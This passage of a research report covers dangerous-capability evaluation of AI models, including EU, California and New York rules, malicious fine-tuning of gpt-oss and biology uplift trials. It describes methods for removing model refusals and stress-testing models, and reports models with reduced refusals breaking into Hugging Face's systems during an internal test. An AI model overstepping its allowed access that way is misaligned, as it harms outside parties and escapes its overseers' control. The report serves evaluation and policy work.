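The Code describes the resources testers need in more detail than the company frameworks do. It gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods. The team should combine technical skill with knowledge of the field, for instance through a doctorate or three years of relevant work. The team should also have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model, and enough computing power for long and repeated runs. It also needs engineers who can find software faults and refusals that make a model look less able than it is.

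Twenty business days is four weeks, while the thief described in the Code works for several months. Specialists may well find in four weeks what would take an attacker months, particularly if they have better access. But the Code doesn't specify a number of attempts or a computing budget, and earlier examples showed that both can strongly affect a result.

Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. A developer can skip this step if it searched early and failed to find anyone qualified, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. It can also skip the step if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The developer must show that the new model scores no higher than the earlier one on lightweight benchmarks and has no materially different risk scenario. Weak elicitation on the new model could therefore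 make it look eligible when it is not.

Public reports offer some evidence of what developers do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the published practices of eight developers with Appendix 3.2. According to one entry, a developer used flexible limits on how long the model could work in cyber tests and reported results over five attempts in some weapons tests. Outsiders can compare five attempts with the number an attacker would have the resources to make, but they cannot tell from the Code whether five is enough.

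### How the Code defines risk tiers

A risk tier in the Code is close to a capability threshold. Signatories write their own tiers for each risk, which must be measurable and based on a model's capabilities but may also include other measures, such as risk estimates. At least one tier must be above what the model has reached. Signatories describe the safeguards each tier would need. For each risk, they also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has already reached.

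Signatories must also allow a safety margin that accounts for under-elicitation, improvements in ability after the test, and safeguards that attackers might defeat. Suppose a tier begins at 50% on a set of tasks and a model scores 43%. If the team's earlier results had turned out about ten points too low, a sensible margin would put the model in the tier. The Code requires the margin to be appropriate but gives no method for calculating it, so another team could choose five points and place the model below the tier.

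A developer may release a model only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the release or withhold the model, and then repeat the assessment. The developer sends the AI Office a report that explains how testers elicited the model's abilities and compares the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so regulators can look for obvious failures, such as a model refusing questions in a test of its knowledge.

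### California's definition of catastrophic risk

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the text in a database of AI laws, contains the definition on which its duties depend. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do one of three things in that incident:

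- provide "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

"Expert-level" describes the quality of the help, so the definition applies whether the model gives that help to a student or a trained virologist. The definition covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If skilled criminals direct a model through each stage of an attack, the incident seems to fall outside this part of the definition, however much the model contributed.

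The law also excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). A developer can therefore use textbooks and websites as a baseline, but not a rival's chatbot or an open-weight model. Microsoft's framework does include open-weight models among the tools already available. The EU Code also takes them into account, but only for security. A developer need not protect a model that is less capable than one anyone can download.

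SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that describes how they define and assess capability thresholds and how they apply safeguards based on the results. The law doesn't name a threat actor for those thresholds or specify how to elicit capabilities. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of the bill did "not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' plans. The enacted law takes the same approach.

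A developer's own wording therefore becomes a legal obligation. This gives company frameworks more weight, but it may also encourage vague promises. A regulator could prove a breach if a company promised a hundred attempts at every task and made fifty, but would find a promise of "significant effort" much harder to enforce. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

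### New York's version

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53. It also lets the developer decide which threat actor to assume and how to elicit the model's capabilities.

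Developers in New York must describe "in detail" how they handle thresholds and the other subjects in their frameworks, while California's law requires only a description. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, treats the required frameworks as identical. Still, officials could cite the extra words to reject a framework that only promised thorough testing. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can also write rules to implement the Act, and may consider requiring developers to report or publish more information.

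The penalties differ widely from the EU's. California caps them at $1 million per violation. New York caps them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, down from $10 million and $30 million before the amendment. The EU's maximum is 3% of turnover, which would be $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion.

A New York bill that state senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in May 2026 would require the new office to set minimum standards for large developers' frameworks, in order to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk. LegiList's *S 10456* (2026) lists the bill as in committee. Its summary does not mention elicitation, but the office could presumably use this power to specify which attackers a threshold must cover and how much effort a test must involve.

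### How OpenAI translates these duties

OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 as the framework that California requires and as the public summary of the separate framework it maintains under the EU Code. The document's four risk categories come from the EU, and its level of harm comes from California. Severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, whereas OpenAI's Preparedness Framework refers to thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

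The capability thresholds have not dropped along with this much lower figure, because the upper two tiers for biological and chemical weapons keep the Preparedness Framework's wording. That wording leaves out models that help an expert make a known weapon. Such a model could contribute to 60 deaths, a severe harm under the new document, without clearly reaching either tier.

OpenAI defines its tiers in words and meets the EU's demand for measurable tiers indirectly, through preset scores on its automated tests. For harmful manipulation, it describes its approach as exploratory and publishes no table of tiers. It thinks monitoring after release suits this risk better than testing beforehand. That may be right, but the Code lets developers replace tiers with other criteria only for risks outside its four named categories, which include manipulation.

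The document also does not explain how OpenAI's testers match the misuse actors in its scenarios. In it, OpenAI commits only to state-of-the-art evaluations and appropriate safety margins. Signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted framework, so regulators may have details that the public version lacks.

### Guidance from the US and UK institutes

Official guidance in the United States and Britain does not bind developers. The US AI Safety Institute, then part of the federal standards agency NIST, issued a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) in January 2025. "Dual-use" here means that a model can serve harmful purposes as well as legitimate ones. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the draft's practices are voluntary, and the agency took comments until 15 March.

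Voluntary guidance can still gain some legal force. California and New York both require large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and agreed industry best practices. If a developer wrote into its framework that it would follow a NIST evaluation method, it would then have to do so.

The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models but, as the EU chapter's chairs pointed out, has no regulation to enforce. Its advice on elicitation can still influence developers because of its expertise. The advice can also contribute to the state of the art that signatories of the EU Code must reach in their tests.

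### A model that only experts can make dangerous

A hypothetical model gives ordinary users and biology graduates nothing useful for making a weapon, but a team of ten specialists with a year and $2 million can build a scaffold that draws out much more. With the model's help, they could make a known pathogen that they could not have made otherwise, and releasing it could kill several hundred people. The developer's thresholds mention only novices.

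In a variant, the model is no help with weapons, but a similar team can use it to break into many well-defended companies at once. The team directs the model throughout, and the damage exceeds $1 billion.

| Rule | The team makes a known pathogen | The team directs a cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Developer must test for it, estimate the risk and justify release | Same duties |
| SB 53 | Within the definition of catastrophic risk, but safeguards depend on the developer's own thresholds | Apparently outside the definition |
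| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As under SB 53 | As under SB 53 |
| NIST draft | No binding duty | No binding duty |
| OpenAI's framework | No tier clearly fits | Probably Tier 2 |

The EU Code is the only one of these that would require the developer to look for the ability. Even if the developer had written scenarios only about novices, state-of-the-art elicitation should uncover at least some of what specialists could get from the model. The developer would then have to explain how thresholds limited to novices kept the weapons risk acceptable. Because the Code has developers estimate the probability of harm as well as its severity, the developer could argue that very few specialist teams exist and that fewer still want to kill. If the AI Office accepted that argument, the developer could release the model without further safeguards.

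In California, the developer could test the model with graduates, find nothing and publish a summary of that result. If it learned what specialists could do, its thresholds would still not require more safeguards, but it could no longer safely claim that the model posed no catastrophic risk. A developer that never tested the model with specialists would have less to disclose, so companies have a reason not to test beyond the actors they have named.

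The cyberattack shows how a company's framework can cover cases that the statute does not. OpenAI's Tier 2 refers to substantial help for small organisations, which fits this team well if the model removes a bottleneck that had kept such attacks from growing. Because state law requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks, a regulator might try to enforce OpenAI's promised safeguards in this case. OpenAI could reply that the law defines those frameworks as protocols for catastrophic risks, and that an attack directed by humans is not such a risk.

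## How do testers estimate what a determined adversary could get from a model?

Testers imitate the attacker. They decide who the attacker is and what access that person would have, then remove the model's refusals, give the model tools and let it try many times. If outsiders will be able to download the model, testers also train it further. In adversary-matched elicitation, testers stop where the attacker's skill, money or time would run out. In maximal elicitation, they continue until more effort no longer raises the model's score or their own resources run out. Both methods work best for estimating what attackers with fewer resources than the laboratory could do, and provide only weak evidence about what states could do.

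### Who is the attacker, and what can they reach?

For adversary-matched elicitation, testers need a description of the attacker specific enough to set a budget. Zhang cites one from RAND, a US research organisation that studied who might steal a model's parameters. RAND's five tiers run from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable institutions. The second tier is one person who is proficient in information security and has a few weeks, personal equipment and up to $10,000. In 2024, the AI company Magic described a talented computer science undergraduate who works for three months and spends $1 million on computing. A tester can turn either description into a deadline and a number of attempts.

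Most developers give their testers less guidance. Four of the twelve company policies in Zhang's survey describe no attacker for weapons or cyberattacks. Even Microsoft, which ties testing effort to the attacker's resources, scored only 75% for this in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, partly because it does not say how much computing its testers would use for fine-tuning. Maximal elicitation avoids the problem because the only limit is what the testers can do. But the result is harder to interpret because it doesn't correspond to any particular attacker.

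An adversary's access to the model determines which methods they can use. In the tests that the Frontier Model Forum describes, weaker adversaries rely on common jailbreaks and easily available tools, while stronger ones can remove the model's safety restrictions. In maximal elicitation, testers use the fullest access they have, even if the developer will never release the model's parameters.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can rule out misuse only if testers are better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. Having more access to the model than attackers do can give testers this advantage. They lose it if someone steals the parameters, so a developer that relies on such a test to call its model safe is also relying on its own security.

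### Removing refusals and adding tools

To make a helpful-only model, developers usually train the model a little more, rewarding it for complying with requests it would have refused. In maximal elicitation, this removes refusals as an obstacle. In adversary-matched elicitation, the helpful-only model represents what an attacker with a jailbreak could use. This favors the attacker, because a real jailbreak may work on some requests and fail on others. Testers could instead look for their own jailbreaks, but their results would go out of date as soon as the developer blocked the ones they found.

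Testing these models can be dangerous. OpenAI said that in July 2026, during an internal evaluation, models with reduced refusals for cyber requests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Testers also use tools and scaffolds. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists the usual techniques: prompts that break a task into parts, access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would have. Barnett and Thiergart give an older example, in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws in one published test. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt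 and all of them when allowed several attempts.

For a maximal test, the laboratory builds the best scaffold it can, while for an adversary-matched test, testers have to ask what scaffold the attacker could build or download. AISI points out that malicious users differ in their skill with these techniques, in whether they know the subject well enough to write good prompts and judge the answers, and in how much computing they can afford.

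The two approaches also differ in how testers respond to a failed run. The Frontier Model Forum recommends distinguishing between problems that are easy to fix, limitations that only some adversaries could overcome, and real gaps in the model's ability. Testers should always repair a bad prompt or a broken tool, because almost any attacker would. They should spend three weeks working around a harder limitation only if the assumed attacker would do the same.

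### How repeated attempts change the odds

An attacker who fails can often try again. If a model has a 2% chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^100 ≈ 87%

The chance of at least one success passes 50% at the 35th attempt and reaches 99% at about the 228th. A tester who tried the task only once would most likely have recorded a failure.

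The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, that an attacker who fails only has to try again, and that the attacker can recognise a success. The table shows how the 87% changes when one of these assumptions fails. The figures for the correlation and the risk of a lockout are invented.

| Conditions for up to 100 attempts at 2% each | Chance that the attacker ends up with a success |
|---|---|
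| All three assumptions hold | 87% |
| Attempts repeat many of the same mistakes | 18% |
| After each failure, a 5% chance that the target locks the attacker out | 29% |
| Attacker cannot tell right answers from wrong ones and picks one at random | 2% |

Attempts are rarely independent, since a model that misunderstands a task once will often misunderstand it again. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a study by OpenAI researchers, allow for this by adding an exponent α to the formula:

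chance of success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

The attempts are independent when α is 1. When α is 0.5, as in the second row of the table, 100 attempts are equivalent to only 10 independent ones, and the attacker would need 10,000 attempts to get back to 87%.

An average score also may not show how much repeated attempts would help. A model that scores 2% on a set of fifty tasks may solve each task once in fifty tries, or it may always solve one task and never the other 49. With a hundred attempts at each task, the share solved at least once would rise to about 87% in the first case and stay at 2% in the second. Testers need to repeat individual tasks to tell these cases apart.

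A failed attempt sets an attacker back more on some targets than on others. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes targets that an attacker can reset from targets that change after each attempt. An attacker can copy a program and attack the copy as often as they like, but they can't practise this way on a login page that locks the account after a few wrong passwords. For targets like the login page, Wei and colleagues set the number of attempts to one and assume that the attacker practises elsewhere.

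In cybersecurity, the attacker usually knows when an attempt has worked, because a file opens or a password works. Laboratory protocols take much longer to check, but even a rough check helps a great deal. Suppose an expert reads 100 draft protocols, of which about two are right, and accepts 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. About 12 drafts remain, and each has about a 16% chance of being right. Someone who can test three of them in the lab then has about a 40% chance of success, compared with 6% for three drafts picked at random from the original 100.

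Testers often count a model as successful if any of its k attempts is right, a measure called pass@k. They can identify a right attempt because they already have the answer. This scoring is reasonable for a maximal test, but in an adversary-matched test it assumes that the attacker can always tell which attempt is right. A hacker may be able to do that, but a novice in biology almost certainly can't.

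### How much computing should a test allow?

Testers can also let a single attempt run for longer. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular gave models much larger budgets than is usual in cyber tests. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt (a token is a word or part of one). For about 8% of AISI's tasks, the models succeeded only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. On average, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points.

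These budgets are small in dollar terms. A run at AISI's limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. RAND's lone professional, with $10,000, could pay for about a thousand average runs. So testers who allow ten short attempts at a cyber task may be spending less than even a fairly modest attacker could.

In *More compute, more capability*, AISI recommends reporting a curve that shows how the score rises with the token budget. One recent model had an 80% success rate on cyber tasks that take a human expert about 40 minutes when it had 2.5 million tokens, and on tasks of about four hours when it had 50 million. In one simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

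Testers can use the curve for both kinds of elicitation. For an adversary-matched estimate, they read off the score at the attacker's budget. If prices fall and that budget buys more, they can update the estimate without a new test. For a maximal estimate, they keep raising the budget until the curve flattens. If it is still rising when they stop, they have not found the maximum.

Irregular estimates an attacker's cost per success by dividing the cost of all attempts, including failures, by the number of successes. If 50 runs at $10 each produce two successes, each success costs $250. A criminal who expects to earn $100,000 from a break-in would pay that. As testers allow longer runs, the cost per success usually falls at first because more runs succeed, then rises because testers are paying to continue runs that have already gone wrong.

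Extra computing helps on some tasks but not others. AISI found the largest gains on tasks where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. On a set of health questions, every model's score levelled off within the usual computing budget.

An attacker can also use computing power to improve the system before using it. Wei and colleagues tested this on an open-weight model with the equivalent of eight hours on one H100, a widely used AI chip. They tried more attempts, longer attempts, prompts that the model revised after failing, a scaffold that the model rewrote, and further training on the model's own successful solutions. Success on puzzles from a high-school security competition rose by more than 40% relative to the starting point, without help from a stronger model or outside information. The test set had only 36 easy puzzles, but any organised group could use far more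 computing power.

### Further training before a model's parameters become public

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats worst-case testing with adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before an open-weight release. Outsiders can also edit a model's parameters directly, merge it with other models or use it to train a new one, so the developer has to consider the many models that could be derived from it. Adversary-matched testers choose the changes that their assumed attacker has the resources to make. Maximal testers would try to find the most dangerous derived model that anyone could make.

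The most detailed public example is OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models released in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues tested the larger model before its release. They write that developers of open-weight models had previously estimated possible harm by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests, although users can remove those refusals.

OpenAI assumes an attacker who has technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who can't build a comparable model from scratch. The obstacle is probably expertise more than money. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models, took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that would cost $4.2 million, excluding research and failed experiments.

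Wallace and colleagues call their method malicious fine-tuning. They first trained the model to refuse almost no unsafe requests, without reducing its general abilities. They then trained one version for biology, with a web browser and specialist material, and another for cybersecurity, with a command line and competition puzzles. They left out AI self-improvement, OpenAI's third tracked category, because the model was far from the High threshold there. The test was adversary-matched in form because they specified an attacker, but they used OpenAI's own best training methods, which brought it close to maximal elicitation.

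### What the gpt-oss tests found

The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High in both fields. If the fine-tuned gpt-oss did no better than o3, it was probably below High as well.

| Biology test | Score of human experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about the stages of making a biological weapon | About 20% | Above | Below |
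| Multiple-choice questions on knowledge that experts rarely write down | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | About level |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 42% for the median expert | Below | Below |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below | Below |

A "strong expert" is one who did better than about 80% of the experts tested. Wallace and colleagues put gpt-oss one point ahead of o3 on the multiple-choice questions, while OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) ranks o3 first, but the gap is too small to affect the conclusion.

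Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Asking many copies of the model and taking the most common answer did not help. This fits the earlier arithmetic, because voting does not select a correct answer that only a few copies give.

In cybersecurity, the extra training achieved very little. On professional-level competition puzzles, the fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3. Without hints, no model completed any of the five simulated network attacks, though Wallace and colleagues expected a professional to manage all five. They tried other kinds of training and scaffolding, and none added more than four points. They estimated from their fitted curve that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. They note that a well-funded group could make that many attempts while searching public code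 for flaws, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

Wallace and colleagues also asked whether gpt-oss would add to what people could already do with existing open-weight models. In biology it was generally the strongest of the open-weight models they tested, but on most tests another one came close. In further tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. The comparison probably made the other models look safer than they are, because Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only gpt-oss. DeepSeek R1 might also have scored higher with the same fine-tuning.

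The baseline changed during the study. OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, but before the study ended, two more Chinese developers released Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and gpt-oss no longer looked like a significant advance. Wallace and colleagues warn that a changing baseline is dangerous because a series of open-weight releases, each only slightly better than the last, could eventually reach High or Critical.

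OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, even after fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release the model. They do not treat the scores alone as decisive, because OpenAI also weighs threat models and available safeguards.

### METR's review of the method

METR was one of three outside reviewers OpenAI consulted before the release, along with SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. OpenAI accepted only recommendations about catastrophic risk that it could carry out in 14 business days with data it could obtain, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the model was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the review before METR published it. METR says it removed one reference to a confidential draft but did not change its conclusions.

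The reviewers saw an early draft of the study, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a fine-tuned version of o4-mini, a different OpenAI model. OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments after receiving their comments, so the review could influence the method.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, the only one of four biology tests in which OpenAI's o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. It was therefore especially important that this test worked properly. An earlier version had overestimated performance, and OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models.

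OpenAI made other changes in response to the reviewers:

- It added training data on finding errors in protocols, so that low scores would be less likely to reflect a lack of practice.
- It added TroubleshootingBench, whose protocols are not available online.
- It reported refusals separately from failures of ability.
- It tried a stronger scaffold in the cyber tests and described the assumed attacker more clearly.

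OpenAI acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations, including nine of the twelve they had marked as urgent. It declined to apply best-of-N scaffolding to every test because it expected little gain. A reviewer also suggested dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly, but OpenAI refused because it thought this would leave a major gap. The third rejected proposal was a comparison in which an open model would answer whenever a closed one refused. OpenAI said its closed models seldom refused the mostly harmless test questions, so the comparison would reveal little.

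METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of its six urgent recommendations. The sixth asked for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI answered that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. This is a serious gap because outsiders can see that the fine-tuned model scored below o3 but can't tell how far either model was from the threshold, or which of the tests in the table could have put a model over it.

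### Why these tests can err in both directions

A test can miss what attackers will later achieve. Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers have no principled way to know when they have drawn out everything a model can do. Wallace and colleagues list several ways their own work may have fallen short. They trained on a fairly small amount of data, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also used simple scaffolds and didn't put back the biology documents that OpenAI had removed from the original training data.

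The reasons for failure also matter. In the cyber tests, the model often failed because it managed its time badly, misused tools or gave up on promising approaches too soon. Those look like problems a better scaffold could reduce, whereas a model that doesn't know how a certain kind of attack works would need that knowledge.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends leaving a margin for better techniques or treating results as valid for a limited time. An expiry date is useful for a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer can test again and add safeguards. It's much less useful for an open-weight model, because the developer can't withdraw the copies people already have if a test a year later gives a worrying result, so the margin has to be in place before release.

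Testers can also overestimate what an adversary could get, because few attackers have OpenAI's training software, its researchers or data that biosecurity specialists helped to write. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that assembling some of their biology data probably took more expertise than a novice would have.

For gpt-oss, these advantages strengthen the conclusion, since a less capable team probably couldn't push the model past o3 either. A High result would have been harder to interpret, because it might have depended on resources that no realistic attacker has. But one skilled person can fine-tune an open-weight model and publish it for novices to use, and people have already published many refusal-free versions of other models.

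METR notes that OpenAI left out a related case, in which a biotechnology start-up retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and then releases its own version. An attacker who started from that version would benefit from the start-up's spending as well as their own, so the assumed budget of a few million dollars would no longer be the limit.

### What evaluators cannot know about state actors

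Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outperform amateurs but may not match a state. Testers can't easily find out how far behind a state they are, because the most relevant information is classified. A state weapons programme may have unpublished experimental results, and an intelligence agency may have a collection of software flaws that nobody else knows about. Either could use such material to train a model, and a company can't do the same without the data.

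Testers also don't know what a state can already do without AI, so they can't calculate how much uplift a model would give it. A model that solves a difficult problem in weapons design may save one programme five years but be no help to another that has already solved it.

Testers may not know what access a state has to a model. Barnett and Thiergart report that experts thought determined states could steal the parameters of leading models, and that some may already have done so. If a state has the parameters, a test that assumes an ordinary account would assume less access than the state has.

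It is also uncertain how motivated adversaries would be to elicit a model's capabilities. Skilled organisations may find it easier to do the work themselves than to get it from a model that is no better than their own staff. Barnett and Thiergart expect this to change if models surpass human experts or make attacks possible on a much larger scale, because elicitation would then be worth the effort.

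In February 2026, according to Zhang, Anthropic could not confidently rule out, even after extensive evaluations, that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. The company warned that it might soon be difficult or impossible to rule out that a model had reached its next threshold with its existing methods.

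## How much of a model's ability do real users draw out?

In published trials, people using a model often do worse than the model does alone, though it still helps them a lot with biology problems they can solve at a computer. In the largest public trial in a physical laboratory, novices with AI models completed the main sequence of tasks no more often than novices with only the internet, but the trial was too small to rule out a doubling of their success rate.

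### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone, and 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Everyone received four hours of training in how to use such models.

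Participants then worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their five tasks represented stages in building a virus from its genetic sequence and used harmless materials. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick what they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

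Before the trial, Hong and colleagues chose completion of the three central tasks as the main outcome. Four people who could use models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). The table gives a 95% confidence interval for each ratio, which is roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
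|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate pipetting | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing human cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

Every interval includes 1, the value for no effect. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without. That difference was statistically significant, but Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without correcting for it, which makes a false positive more likely.

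People with models also got further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for every step except the final one of assembling DNA, the share of people who reached it was higher in the model group. Models seem to have helped novices get started, for example by explaining an approach and suggesting materials, more than they helped them finish.

The researchers pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. For the three central tasks together, the pooled model gives 1.32, compared with a raw ratio of 0.79. The raw ratio rests on only nine people who finished, while the pooled model also draws on the tasks where more people succeeded. The pooled figure is probably the better guess, but the researchers chose this analysis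 after seeing the results.

### Which harmful effects could the trial have missed?

The difference in the main outcome was −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −9.9 to 6.9. An increase of 6.9 points would raise the novices' success rate from 6.6% to 13.5%, roughly doubling it. The upper end of the interval for the ratio, 2.62, would raise it to about 17%. The trial's results don't rule out either increase, and either could matter a great deal if the task involved a real weapon.

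Hong and colleagues had expected the tasks to be much easier. They planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish, and experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes in either group, the trial would probably have missed a near doubling of the success rate. It had a 36% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to about 12% (a doubling of the odds) and a 73% chance of detecting a rise to about 17% (a tripling of the odds).

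The result is still evidence against larger effects. The researchers designed the trial to detect a rise of about 22 points, which lies far outside the interval. Despite the high scores of mid-2025 models on virology questions, an untrained person using one could not do most of this work.

The organisers provided the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of carrying one product through from start to finish. The success rates are therefore probably higher than a real attacker's would be, but that doesn't show whether models would help more or less with the missing stages. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

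### Large gains on computer-based tasks

Novices with models of the same generation did much better on tasks that ended with an answer on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave problems from eight sets of biology tests to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten participants without science backgrounds, who had degrees in subjects such as English or film, answered written questions, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 could program, and most of them did one long coding task each, either with models or without.

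Models raised average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds ratio = [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)]

Here p₁ is the success rate with models and p₀ is the rate without them. The ratio p₁/p₀, which is closer to what "times more accurate" usually means, is about 3.4. That is still a large gain, and it is above Hong and colleagues' pooled range.

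On a test of practical virology problems, novices scored 28% with models and 5% without. Experts scored 22%, and novices with models also beat the experts on two of the other three tests with an expert score. The comparison favoured the novices, who had up to an hour and a half for each question on the virology test, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes and no AI.

Participants with models showed no gain on one task, designing a virus in several steps. They scored 53%, against 58% for those without models. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which they think removed much of the advantage of having a model. If they are right, part of the gain on other tasks came from help with finding information, and an attacker who already had the right papers would gain less.

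Zhang and colleagues also tested models without a human partner:

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Working with human pathogens | 41% | 41% on average |
| Molecular biology techniques | 25% | 49% |
| LAB-Bench, practical biology research | 42% | 61% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, very hard academic questions | 28% | 11% on average, 21% for the best |

On the molecular biology test, a novice who copied a good model's answers would have scored about twice as well as the average novice who worked with one. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Many tried to check the answers, but someone who doesn't know the subject may reject a right answer as easily as a wrong one. On Humanity's Last Exam, novices working with models did better than the models alone, perhaps because they could question several models and compare the replies. A few participants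 had found some of those questions online, which makes that row less reliable.

The two trials are consistent with each other. A test question written by an expert already contains the relevant facts and technical terms, so a novice can paste it into a model. In the laboratory, novices had to work out what to ask and then carry out the instructions by hand. Participants in both groups of Hong and colleagues' trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. A video can show what a healthy cell culture looks like or how to handle one without contaminating it, which is hard to learn from text.

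### Doctoral biologists and a virus protocol

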